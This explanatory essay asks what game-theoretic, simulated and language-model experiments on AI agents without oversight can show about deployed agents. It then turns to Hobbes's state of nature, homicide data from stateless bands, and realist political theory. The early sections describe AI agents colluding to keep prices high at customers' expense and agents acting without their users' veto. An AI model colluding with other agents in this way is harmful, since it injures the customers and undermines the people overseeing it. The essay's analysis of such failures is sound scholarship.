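# What models of AI agents without oversight can show about deployed systems

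## AI agents without a common authority: the question and the basic concepts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, with limited human direction. Companies use such agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some of these agents now encounter agents that someone else deployed. Researchers model these encounters with mathematical games, computer simulations, and experiments in which language models play against one another. Many of these setups include no authority that could enforce rules on the agents.

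A model of agents without oversight supports conclusions about deployed agents, the ones doing work for users, only if something connects the agents and conditions in the model to those outside it. People skip this step when they infer that deployed agents will collude, fight or cooperate because agents in the model did, though the conclusion may well be right in a particular case. What would count as a connection depends on what "agent" and "without oversight" mean in the model, and each term can mean several things.

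### What counts as an agent, and where agents meet

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 prominent products and declined to choose among the definitions on offer. They required four properties instead:

- **Autonomy:** the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from its user.
- **Goal complexity:** it breaks a high-level objective into steps. As a working test, it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
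- **Environmental interaction:** it can change things as well as talk about them, so it needs write access to a computer.
- **Generality:** it copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, begins with how an AI agent works. A large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. The software around the model, called the "harness", turns its text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. The harness may also include checkpoints where a person must approve the next action, so two products built on the same language model can differ a good deal in how freely they act.

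Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and rule-based automation also run a loop of this kind, though they would fail the generality test. The distinction matters because some of the best-known simulations of ungoverned agents use small programs that can only set a price. Findings about those programs are about agents in one sense of the word, and anyone who applies them to a coding assistant needs to show why they carry over.

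AI agents already interact through shared code. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together, a contributor proposes a change by opening a "pull request", which the project's maintainers accept or reject. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found about 2.8 million pull requests by agents in public records from January 2024 to April 2026. In 45,269 of them (1.6%), one AI product wrote the change and a different AI product reviewed it. The dataset covers only AI reviews, so humans may have reviewed the same changes.

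The clearest case in markets is high-frequency trading, which is older than language models. Fairly simple programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, faster than any person can react. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and forecasts that personal assistants could plausibly come to haggle with one another at high speed as well.

AI agents also interact on online platforms such as Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented there up to 6 October. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), these agents are also used elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents, so the site brings together deployed systems rather than agents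 in a laboratory. It is harder to say how much of the activity is the agents' own. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced 1.5 million registered accounts to roughly 17,000 human operators and found that the site could not check whether an account was autonomous.

Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few had set out to make their internal agents coordinate, apart from coding tools that split a job among worker agents. So anyone applying a model of many interacting agents to a deployed system should first check that the system's agents interact. Agents working for different people in a company may do so through a shared document, calendar or codebase. A company may also wrongly assume that its agent won't interact with others, for example if it builds the agent to serve human customers and a customer sends an agent of their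 own.

### Four things that "without oversight" can remove

Oversight is the ability of a person or institution to set rules for agents, watch them, and stop or correct them. It involves four roles. A rule-maker decides what the agents may do, a monitor watches what they do, an enforcer penalizes violations, and a human with the power to halt the agents can do so whether or not they have broken a rule. Real products combine these roles in different ways, so Staufer and colleagues record approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops as separate items for each agent. A modeler can likewise remove one role and keep the others.

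In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) imagine agents spread across the open internet, each negotiating or gathering information for its own user, with no shared protocol and no mechanism for settling disputes. Nobody makes rules for all of these agents, but each user could still watch, correct and switch off their own.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues reporting that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. A model of a project that doesn't review them would leave out the monitor, but the project itself would still have contribution rules, maintainers who could ban an account once they learned it had broken those rules, and a person able to shut the agent down.

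A simulated fishery may have a published quota, a public log of every catch, and a researcher who can halt the run at any moment. It still has no enforcer if a boat that exceeds the quota keeps the fish.

*No human who can step in.* In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees in an office marketplace. Anthropic had designed the market, fixed each budget at $100, let employees see two of the four parallel runs, and promised that the agreed exchanges would take place. But there was "no human intervention once the experiment began": the agents closed deals without asking the people they represented. (Anthropic could presumably have pulled the plug. What the set-up removed was the employees' veto.)

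These differences matter because researchers also describe such settings as anarchy, a term from political theory for interaction among agents with no common authority able to make and enforce rules. The term does not mean disorder. Its classic illustration is Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, the condition of people outside any common authority. Agents under anarchy can still be overseen individually. Two companies whose agents bargain on the open web may each watch their own agent closely and be ready to shut it off, but the agents still deal with each other under anarchy because no authority stands above both. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, no person stepped in, but the setting was not anarchy because one organiser had set the terms for everybody.

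Reid and colleagues similarly sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under "singular governance" one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance" several organisations accept a common framework. In "open environments" there is "no central governing body", though participants may still adopt standards voluntarily. Only open environments come close to anarchy. An ungoverned model, meaning a game, simulation or experiment in which agents interact under anarchy, is therefore primarily a model of open environments. Anyone who uses one to predict how agents behave inside a single firm has to explain why the firm's authority over them makes no difference.

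### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of ungoverned agents is a mathematical game worked out on paper. A game specifies the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of play, which is a single move when two players meet once and choose at the same time. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player.

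Suppose two firms' agents use the same free web service. Each agent can limit its requests ("cooperate") or flood the service ("defect"). In the table, agent A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The table is symmetric, so B also does better by defecting. Both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

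Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Check the other cells. From mutual cooperation, either agent can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can move from 0 to 1. From mutual defection, a lone switch to cooperation takes an agent from 1 down to 0, so neither moves. A promise made beforehand would not help, since breaking it costs nothing. (Repeated meetings can change the answer, because an agent can then respond to what the other did last time.)

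If we add oversight back to the model, a rule against flooding changes the payoffs in the table only if it is enforced, for example with a fine. With a fine of 3 for each defection, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is worse than 3, and defecting against a defector yields 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than 0. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any fine above 2 has this effect if the monitor catches every breach. If it catches only half, the expected fine is half the nominal one, so the nominal fine has to exceed 4.

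So the gloomy result depends on payoffs that contain no penalty, and a fairly modest penalty reverses it. The mathematics is sound, but a deployed agent may not face the payoffs in the table or choose in the way the argument supposes.

### Three kinds of ungoverned model

The prisoner's dilemma is an example of a *solved game*. The analyst writes down the payoffs, assumes that each player picks whatever serves it best, and deduces the outcome without running any software. Because the players' behaviour is assumed, the deduction applies only to agents that choose in roughly that way.

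In a *simulation of learning programs*, the players learn by trial and error, rather than being assumed to know their best strategy from the start. The researcher gives simple programs a set of possible moves, and the programs try them, receive a payoff each time and shift towards the moves that have earned high payoffs. The researcher doesn't specify their final behaviour and has to run the simulation to see what they settle on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a much-discussed study of this type, by Calvano and colleagues (2020), on pricing programs. The programs' behaviour depends on the learning rule, the length of training and the payoffs.

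In an *experiment with language-model agents*, the researcher describes a situation in words, assigns each model a role, and treats its replies as moves. The models' behaviour depends on their prior training and the wording of the scenario, as well as the payoffs the researcher intended. Hammond and colleagues describe two examples. In GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language models share a resource such as a fishing lake or a common pasture. In a study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), they control eight nation-states.

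The language-model experiment may use the same model as a commercial product, which is a real advantage. But the deployed product also has a harness, tools, approval checkpoints and an owner with something to lose, and an experiment can leave out all of these. Using the same model therefore does not by itself make the experiment the most realistic of the three. The solved game has a different advantage: its assumptions are all explicit, so critics can examine them.

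### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars both need to let an ambulance through, but one pulls over to the left and the other to the right.
- **Conflict:** agents with different but partly overlapping objectives fail to cooperate. The term is broad here, and covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual defection in the web-service game qualifies.
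- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as when sellers keep prices up together.

The taxonomy covers agents that pursue their objectives competently. Hammond and colleagues deal separately with failures caused by incompetence or by weaknesses an attacker can exploit.

The same payoff table can describe different situations. Suppose the two agents are sellers, "cooperate" means keeping the price high, and "defect" means undercutting. The outcome that gives each agent 3 is then collusion at the customers' expense, and the outcome that gives each agent 1 is ordinary competition. The table doesn't include the customers, so readers can't tell whether a report that agents "cooperated without oversight" is good or bad news until they know who else the outcome affects.

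## Deciding whether the ungoverned condition is a supposition or a fact

Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known account of the state of nature, or life without a common authority, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that everyone would be at war with everyone else, and he hoped this prospect would frighten his readers into obeying their existing government. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether he was describing a hypothetical condition or a real one. On the hypothetical reading, he supposes the state of nature for the sake of argument, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has lived in it. On the empirical reading, people live in it or once did, and their experience is evidence for or against his account.

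### From rough equality to war

Hobbes's argument, as reconstructed in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* (Hoekstra 2007), begins with rough equality. Even stronger or cleverer people aren't safe, because weaker people can join forces or wait until they are asleep. Few people consider themselves inferior anyway. Everyone can therefore hope to get what they want. When two people want the same thing and neither accepts that it belongs to the other, each may try to subdue or kill the other. Hobbes calls this cause of quarrel competition.

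Another cause is diffidence, which in Hobbes's day meant distrust. Suppose someone tries to stay out of trouble by growing food on a quiet plot. Others now have a reason to come and take the crop, and perhaps to enslave or kill the grower. Waiting for them is dangerous, so it makes sense to attack first, which Hobbes calls anticipation. The safest course is to master as many people as possible. Everyone can work this out, so even people who would have been content with little must prepare to conquer their neighbours.

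Hobbes adds glory, the desire for reputation, which leads people to fight over insults when nothing scarce is at stake. He calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, because people are ready to fight and no authority exists to stop them. Nobody can count on keeping the results of long work, so there are no arts, letters or engineering, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes reminds readers who doubt this that they lock their doors even in a country with laws and punishments. In his account, people escape this condition through a covenant, an agreement that sets up a sovereign (a ruler or assembly with the power to punish).

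Hobbes could have tried to derive war from a single motive. Hoekstra counts it as a strength that he gives three, because the conclusion then holds whether people are mostly greedy, mostly frightened or mostly proud. A mixed population may reach war sooner, since the frightened have more reason to strike first when they know that some of their neighbours are greedy or proud. (Commentators often restate the argument as a prisoner's dilemma, which tends to drop the parts that don't fit.)

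### Hobbes's examples

Hobbes expected the objection that no such condition had ever existed. He conceded that "it was never generally so, over all the world", but claimed that people in many places were living that way as he wrote. He offered three examples, and Hoekstra finds a problem with each.

Hobbes wrote that the peoples of America had no government except within small families. This exception causes a problem. Either a family's authority ends the state of nature, so the Americans were not in it, or families can exist within the state of nature, which is then not a war of each individual against every other. Hobbes never settled on one answer. His evidence was also poor, since his list of what the natural condition lacks adapts a stock formula that Europeans had used for "uncivilised" peoples since Columbus.

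Civil war was Hobbes's most familiar example. He wrote that one could see from it what life would be like without a common power. That wording could mean that civil war is a real case of the state of nature or only an illustration of it, though Hoekstra thinks other passages favour a real case. In civil war too, the fighting is between factions, and it comes after government has broken down.

The last example is the relation of sovereigns to one another. Hobbes compared rulers to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he also said that their hostility protects their subjects and does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without government. So by his own account, people can lack a common authority without being miserable, and something besides its absence must explain the misery. The philosopher J. R. Lucas later offered a possible explanation: the attacker always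 has the advantage among individuals, while the defender often does among nations. This is an empirical claim that would have to be checked.

### The state of nature as a thought experiment

The hypothetical reading avoids these difficulties because it does not rely on the examples. It takes people as they are, supposes that the law and its enforcement are gone, and works out how they would behave. C. B. Macpherson, a political theorist who wrote on Hobbes in the 1960s, called the state of nature a logical hypothesis rather than a historical one.

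Jean-Jacques Rousseau said much the same of his own state of nature, which was far gentler than Hobbes's. Near the start of the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he asked readers to take his inquiries as hypothetical and conditional reasoning meant to clarify the nature of things, not as a historical account of how they began. Yet he also objected that Hobbes had described people whom society had already shaped, since the pursuit of glory seems to need an audience. That objection concerns real human beings, so Rousseau still needed facts about what people are like, even though he didn't present his story as history.

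Other theorists use the thought experiment to ground a hypothetical covenant: if you would agree to a sovereign in the state of nature, you ought to obey the one you have. Hoekstra doubts that an agreement I might have made in other circumstances can bind me as a real one does, and he sees little sign that Hobbes thought it could. On the first point, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Defenders answer that the thought experiment shows what people have good reason to accept. That is a respectable aim, but its success depends largely on whether life without the state really is as bad as the thought experiment assumes.

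Evidence can bear on the state of nature even if nobody has ever lived entirely without authority. Iain Hampsher-Monk, a historian of political thought, compares the state of nature to a perfect vacuum, which may never exist. He holds that people behave more as Hobbes described as sovereign authority weakens. Researchers can therefore test the prediction in places where government is weak.

### Why Hoekstra reads it as a real condition

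Most of Hobbes's predecessors placed the natural condition at the beginning of human history. Hobbes did not, and he even admitted that Adam governed his family. On Hoekstra's reading, people are in the natural condition whenever they are without a commonwealth, whether they have yet to set one up or theirs has collapsed. The condition can also exist alongside commonwealths, because they are in it towards one another. Proof that early humans lived peacefully would therefore not refute Hobbes outright.

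Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes meant his premises to be true generally but not universally. Hoekstra also rejects the view that the natural condition is a limiting case, like the frictionless surface in physics, which real surfaces approach but never reach. A theorist who wanted such a case would start from the fewest and simplest assumptions, but Hobbes lists several motives, calls them only the "principal" ones, and allows that people differ. Hobbes also sets aside science because very few people have it, and he considers generosity too rare to rely on to make people keep their promises.

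Evidence that most people lack the motives Hobbes lists would count against him, as would evidence that people with those motives regularly live together in peace without a sovereign. A handful of generous people would not, since he has already allowed for them.

### The Hobbesian hypothesis

The fullest attempt to test Hobbes against such evidence comes from a philosopher and an anthropologist, Widerquist and McCall (2017), in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy*. Their target is wider than Hobbes. It takes in contractarianism, the family of theories that justify the state by an agreement that its subjects have made or would have reason to make. They reduce the usual argument to three lines:

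1. An institution may justly be imposed on people if everyone is better off under it than they could reasonably expect to be without it.
2. Everyone is in fact better off under the state than they could reasonably expect to be without it.
3. So the state is justified.

The first line is a moral principle, which they call the Lockean proviso after John Locke. The second is a factual claim, which they call the "Hobbesian hypothesis", and the conclusion does not follow without it. They complain that philosophers have argued at length about the moral principle but taken the factual claim as obvious.

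Some philosophers reply that the state of nature is pure fiction and needs no factual support. Widerquist and McCall answer with a parody in which a Giant Chicken kills off the human race as soon as there is no government. This story is also fiction, so by the same reasoning it would justify the state in ruling unwilling people, even to their harm. Nobody would accept this, so those who defend the Hobbesian story as fiction must explain why it is better without saying that it more plausibly describes what would happen.

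The parody works against anyone who claims to need no facts, but it doesn't show which facts are needed. A defender of Hobbes could say that his story is better than the parody because its premises about fear, greed and pride are true, and could support them with evidence from ordinary life. Widerquist and McCall allow that a theory might in principle justify the state without any claim about small stateless societies, but they say they haven't found one that does so consistently. When Widerquist presented the work to philosophers, usually half the audience thought the evidence refuted the theories, while the other half accepted the evidence but denied that the theories depended on it.

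They also argue that supporters of the hypothesis have the heavier burden of proof. The hypothesis covers every way of living without a state, so its supporters have to consider all of them, while a critic needs only one society that has no sovereign and does not fit Hobbes's description. This is right for a universal claim, and Hobbes did write that outside civil states "there is always war of every one against every one". The argument is less decisive if Hoekstra is right about the premises, because one peaceful society does not refute a claim about what generally happens. Refuting that kind of claim would require knowing how common peaceful stateless societies are, and the record of stateless peoples is too sparse to establish this.

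To justify the state to each person under it, a defender must show that everyone fares worse without a state, and a single counterexample defeats that claim. The claim that people usually fare worse without a state is much less vulnerable to counterexamples, but a defender who relies on it can no longer tell every subject that the state has made them better off.

### Violence in stateless societies

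Widerquist and McCall take their counterexamples from hunter-gatherer bands, nomadic groups of about 15 to 50 people. A band has no government or recognised leader. Its members settle disputes by talking, by force or by going separate ways. A band therefore fits Hobbes's definition of the natural condition, so we can ask whether life in one matches his description of life in that condition.

The table gives some of the homicide rates that Widerquist and McCall take from a survey by the anthropologist Robert Kelly, with rates from state societies for comparison.

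| Population | Homicides per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Batek (Malaysia) | 1 |
| Hadza (East Africa) | 6.6 |
| Ju/'hoansi (Kalahari) | 42 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 500 |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 1,018 |
| Japan, 2011 | 0.3 |
| United States, 2011 | 4.7 |
| World, 2010 | 6.6 |
| East St. Louis (United States), 2013 | 86 |
| San Pedro Sula (Honduras), about 2012 | 169 |

Kelly's list has fifteen groups, and the median is also 169, so the typical band on the list had about the same homicide rate as San Pedro Sula when it was the most murderous city in the world. This counts against the view that foragers are gentle. It also fits poorly with Hobbes, because a city with that rate still has shops, schools and families, so it is hard to say that such a rate makes society impossible.

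Bands are so small that a few deaths can change an individual rate greatly. Counting three killings of Hadza by a neighbouring people raises the Hadza rate from 6.6 to 40. Alcohol contributed to five of eleven murders in one group of Agta in the Philippines, and leaving those five out would lower the rate from 129 to about 70. The Ache and Hiwi figures also include infanticide, suicide and killings by outsiders. Conflict with Paraguayans and with other indigenous peoples accounted for 60 per cent of the violence in the Ache figures.

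The choice of societies matters as much. Richard Wrangham and colleagues calculated that fighting between groups killed a median of 164 per 100,000 people a year in thirteen foraging societies. Widerquist and McCall added eleven societies with little or no such fighting, and the median fell to 20. They don't claim that 20 is correct, since adding other violent societies would raise it again. Nobody has a representative sample, and nobody is likely to get one now that so few stateless peoples are left.

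Anthropologists have long argued over how to read this record. In 1959 Elizabeth Marshall Thomas called the Ju/'hoansi "the harmless people", but Richard Lee later counted enough killings among them to discredit the label. In 1968 Napoleon Chagnon called the Yanomamö of the Amazon "the fierce people". Few specialists now defend either extreme, but they still disagree about how much violence was normal before contact with states. Lawrence Keeley, Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado tend to think that high rates were normal, partly because observers usually found small societies more violent before a state absorbed them than afterwards. Widerquist and McCall think that violence probably rose in the decades just before absorption, as settlers took land and brought alcohol, so observers saw these societies when violence was unusually high. Both accounts fit what the observers saw, and nobody can now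 observe the earlier period to decide between them.

Widerquist and McCall distinguish two claims. The weak violence hypothesis holds that stateless societies are more violent than states. They concede that this is probably true for the average person today, but add that states were themselves very violent for most of their history. The strong hypothesis, which they find in Hobbes, holds that violence without a sovereign is always so bad that people live in constant fear and can achieve little else. They reject it, and the low rates of violence among the Batek and the Hadza give them good reason to.

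Some of their other evidence is weaker. They compare the Yanomamö rate of about 166 with a rate of about 142 among black men in Cleveland in 1969–74, and argue that if one group lived in a state of nature, so did the other. But the Cleveland figure covers only men, who are usually the more likely victims, while the Yanomamö figure covers a whole population, so the gap between the two groups was wider than the difference between these rates. They also point out that anthropologists chose to live in these societies, which no sane person would do in a war of all against all. That is some evidence, but a visiting researcher has fewer enemies than a resident and can go home.

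Deaths under states complicate the comparison further. France lost over 4 per cent of its population to fighting in the four years of the First World War, a rate of about 900 per 100,000 a year, close to that of the Hiwi. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers murdered perhaps 70 per cent of the Tutsi population within months. Both happened under governments in firm control of the victims, who did not get the safety Hobbes promised in return for obedience.

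### How bands keep the peace

If Hobbes's conclusion fails for bands, some step in his argument must fail too. Widerquist and McCall find that band life weakens each motive he gives for attack. People who often move camp can own only what they can carry. They share food instead of storing it, anyone can make the tools, and there is usually spare land, so an attacker gains very little from robbery. An aggressor also loses standing with his own band and neighbouring ones, so the desire for reputation tends to restrain him. A frightened person has less reason to strike first, because his friends may refuse to back him if he does, and he can often leave instead.

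Bands do use coercion. With no prisons, they sometimes kill a member they judge too dangerous to live with, and the homicide figures include those executions. But bands show that people can restrain one another without a sovereign. Widerquist and McCall think Hobbes went wrong less in his stated premises than in taking for granted a society where people pile up wealth that others can seize. Their explanation is only a sketch, but if it is right, whether people without an authority fight depends on what there is to take, who will hear of an attack, and whether the victim can leave.

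### Life outside the state, beyond violence

The Hobbesian hypothesis is about whether people are better off, which depends on more than safety. In their 2015 article *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, Widerquist and McCall compare other parts of life. One of the more pessimistic studies they cite found that band members worked 49 hours a week, including childcare, cooking and walking. By the nearest comparable count, the average American worked five hours more. About 963 million people worldwide were hungry in 2008, whereas the anthropologist James Woodburn thought it almost inconceivable for a Hadza to die of hunger. For centuries, people also fled from states to mountains, swamps and forests beyond the reach of governments, and most of these refuges disappeared because a state conquered them.

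Widerquist and McCall acknowledge that people in bands lose many children, live shorter lives on average than people in rich states, and sometimes go hungry. But these averages don't show that everyone in a state is better off. In the United States in 1900, the life expectancy of non-white males was 32.5 years, and Widerquist and McCall think a boy in that group would have had better odds of seeing his grandchildren in a South American band. When they asked Hill, who was known for debunking the idea of affluent hunter-gatherers, he replied that one could not say everyone today was better off.

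The book calls the hypothesis false, while the article says it may not have disproved the hypothesis but has raised serious doubt about it. The article's conclusion seems more accurate, because it has no common scale for weighing a longer life against freedom from a boss or a landlord, and a reader who cares most about child mortality will weigh them differently. Still, a claim that literally everyone gains must hold even for the people with the worst lives in states, and its defenders have hardly tried to show that it does.

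### Two replies

Defenders of social contract theory often say that the story of people agreeing to leave the state of nature can be invented, as long as the comparison between life with and without government is true. Widerquist and McCall accept this. They think critics have wasted effort on whether governments began in a contract, when Hobbes himself knew that many began in conquest. They compare the story to the myth of Narcissus, which can warn readers against vanity although nobody ever turned into a flower. The warning is worthless, though, unless self-absorption does harm people. Defenders can likewise dismiss complaints about the history, but they still have to prove the comparison.

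A more serious reply is that bands are the wrong comparison. Seven billion people could not live by foraging, and if every government disappeared tomorrow the likely result would be civil war. Widerquist and McCall grant both points and offer four answers:

- States helped to produce the large population that now makes band life impossible, so it is unfair to use that population in the state's favour.
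- States can influence how large future populations will be, so people who would be better off in a less crowded world can reasonably ask for compensation.
- The reply supposes that either everyone lives under a state or nobody does. A poor person might fairly ask to be compared with someone who slips away while the rest stay.
- Stateless societies existed on every inhabited continent until states replaced them by force, so someone who would have done better in one has a real grievance.

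The appeals to population have limited force. They may show that states deserve less credit, but the population already exists, and anyone deciding whether to bring down a government has to take it into account. The imagined escape and the history of conquest are more persuasive as grounds for compensation. None of the four answers helps predict what would happen if a modern state collapsed. Civil wars and failed governments are much better evidence for that than the Hadza.

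So the two sides are addressing different questions. Evidence from bands bears on whether the state has made everyone better off, and evidence from civil wars bears on what its subjects risk by destroying it. A defender of the state who treats civil war as the alternative has a stronger case, but must give up the claim that people need a sovereign wherever they live together.

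## How realists use anarchy

Two groups of scholars call themselves realists, and both start from the absence of a common authority. Political realists, who work in political theory, argue that we should understand politics from its actual conditions and not derive it from morality. Structural realists, who work in international relations, argue that anarchy among states explains their rivalry better than human nature does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, the two look like separate research programmes, and the political theorists pay little attention to the international relations scholars. The two groups also treat evidence differently, so we can't tell from the label "realist" whether an argument's picture of anarchy rests on observation.

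### Williams's first political question

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to what he called political moralism, settling moral principles first and then applying them to politics. Jubb (2022), in *Political Realism*, traces current political realism to Williams's essay on the subject, published posthumously in 2005. Williams thought moralists misunderstand disagreement because they treat a political opponent as someone who has reasoned badly about morality, when people's political commitments owe a great deal to history, passion and interest.

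Williams started instead from what he called the first political question, how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation". Sleat explains that people need an answer to it before they can take up any other political issue, and that they always need one because no solution is permanent.

Williams described the question as Hobbesian. Hobbes thought a sovereign who keeps the peace has done enough to earn obedience, but Williams held that a state must also be able to justify its power to each person it coerces.

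Williams's question of how people can secure order doesn't by itself commit him to Hobbes's picture of anarchy, because it doesn't specify a sovereign. The hunter-gatherer bands that Widerquist and McCall describe secure order in their own way. Realists rely on Hobbes's picture when they explain why order needs a coercive authority. Jubb writes that groups who share space and resources need common rules but are "rarely able to spontaneously generate and abide by those norms". This is a claim about how often people manage without enforcement, and Jubb gives no figures for it. William Galston, another realist, describes the core challenge of politics as overcoming "anarchy without embracing tyranny", which assumes that anarchy is a condition to escape before looking at any case. *Playing Kant at the Court of King Arthur* makes a related complaint, that realists underestimate how hard it is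 to justify their account of what politics is.

Williams has a reasonable defence, because he wanted political theory to work out what values require "now and around here", and in a modern city evidence from civil wars matters more than evidence from bands. But this makes his claims local, and local claims can turn out to be wrong. For example, Williams sometimes suggested that only a liberal order could be legitimate in the modern world. Jubb thinks this now looks mistaken, because authoritarian governments such as China's often seem to meet their subjects' expectations.

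### Rossi and Argenton on private property

Some political realists rely much more on historical evidence. Rossi and Argenton (2020) use it in *Property, Legitimacy, Ideology* to argue against Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) justifies a minimal state by describing how one could arise.

Nozick's story begins under anarchy, with people who mostly respect one another's rights and enforce those rights themselves. They form associations for mutual protection, which become professional agencies. One agency comes to dominate and turns into a state that only protects people and their property. Nobody plans this, and Nozick argues that it violates no one's rights. He concludes that if a capitalist state could arise this way, such a state can be legitimate.

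The word "could" protects the story from history. Rossi and Argenton accept that no fact about how real states arose can refute it, so they attack one of its premises instead:

1. The people in Nozick's story already treat individual property, including ownership of their own bodies, as a near-inviolable limit on what others may do. He needs them to, because his state exists to protect that property.
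2. Nozick doesn't prove that people have such rights. He relies on readers finding the idea obvious.
3. In most real societies without states, individual property did not have this central place in politics.
4. States gave it that place, partly because doing so served their rulers.
5. So the belief readers find obvious is largely a product of the kind of institution that Nozick uses it to justify.
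6. The appeal of the belief therefore can't count in favour of that institution.

The evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from anthropology and history. Foraging bands and many village societies let individuals own movable goods, but kin groups held the land, and nobody could deny a family access to what it needed to live. Chiefs later took common land for their clans. The archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven early civilisations and found that private landholding spread as rulers compelled farmers to hand over more surplus food. Individual titles also made taxation easier. The Qin state in China, for example, surveyed its cropland and matched each plot to an owner who would pay the tax. Between the 16th and 19th centuries, English landowners used the state to enclose common land, and many people who had lived off it had to look for paid work.

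Rossi and Argenton accept the objection that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and they limit their conclusion to allow for it. People might have a moral right to property even if they all learned of it from the state. Rossi and Argenton compare the belief to a favourable referee's report that an author has written on his own paper. The report might be accurate, but an editor should ignore it, since the author would have praised the paper anyway. A libertarian who wants to use property rights to justify the state must therefore find some other support for them. The argument doesn't affect philosophers who defend property by its consequences or by a worked-out theory of natural rights.

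This reply succeeds against arguments from common sense if the history is right, but it has two weak points. First, Rossi and Argenton acknowledge that some complex foraging societies may have had family property in land before there were chiefs, and they say that even uncertainty about its origins would be enough for their argument. Uncertainty doesn't seem to be enough, because we can't know that an interested party produced a belief if we don't know where it came from. Second, their evidence is mostly about land, while Nozick starts from people's ownership of their own bodies. They suggest that capitalist ideology explains why this starting point seems natural, but they give much less evidence for that claim.

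Nozick's defenders can also say that his story is about people like us, who already care about property, and not about early humans. Rossi and Argenton answer that this makes the argument circular, because the fact that people brought up under capitalism would set it up again doesn't show that their upbringing was good. This circularity is a problem for someone trying to justify the state, but not for someone who only wants to forecast what present-day people would do if their government fell, since a forecast ought to include the habits those people have. So whether a theorist may put habits learned under government into a model of anarchy depends on what the model is for.

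### Waltz's structural realism

Kenneth Waltz set out structural realism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had explained conflict between states by a human lust for power. Waltz rejected this explanation because people are aggressive in some circumstances and not in others. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) shows that Waltz took this objection from Rousseau, who had made it against Hobbes. Waltz wanted to explain conflict by the situation states are in, and took microeconomics as his model. Just as a firm in a competitive market has to watch its costs whatever its owners are like, a state among other states has to watch its security whatever its form of government.

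Waltz defined the structure of a system by its ordering principle, the differences in function between its units, and the distribution of power among them. The ordering principle is either hierarchy, in which a government stands over the units, or anarchy, in which none does. Under anarchy each state must provide for its own survival, which Waltz called self-help. States therefore all perform much the same functions and differ mainly in how powerful they are.

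Self-help leads to balancing. If one state grows much stronger, the others can't be sure what it intends and have nobody to appeal to, so they arm themselves or form alliances against it. Self-help also limits cooperation. A trade deal may benefit both sides, but each has to worry that it will come to depend on the other, or that the other will gain more and later use the advantage against it.

### Useful assumptions and true ones

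Waltz knew that this picture leaves out most of what governments do. Prichard (2024), in *Kenneth Waltz's Kantian moral philosophy*, argues that Waltz never meant it as a description. On this reading, Waltz thought theories are neither true nor false. A theorist proceeds as if the assumptions were true and keeps them if they help explain what would otherwise look like chaos. Waltz wrote that achieving "closeness of fit" would negate theory, much as a map as large as the country would be useless to a traveller. Wæver, in *Waltz's theory of theory*, similarly stresses Waltz's definition of a theory as "a picture, mentally formed".

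In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer quotes Waltz as writing that his theory "requires no assumptions of rationality", although many scholars assume that it depends on states calculating their interests correctly.

Readers disagree about whether Waltz thought his assumptions were true or only useful. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture note compares him with Hobbes and concludes that both drew sweeping conclusions from a few assumptions that they took to be broadly true. Humphreys (2012), in *Another Waltz*, finds that Waltz's stated method, his theory and his treatment of real cases don't fit together comfortably. A critic can refute the assumptions directly if Waltz claimed they were true, but if he claimed only that they were useful, the critic has to show that they don't serve the purpose he gave them.

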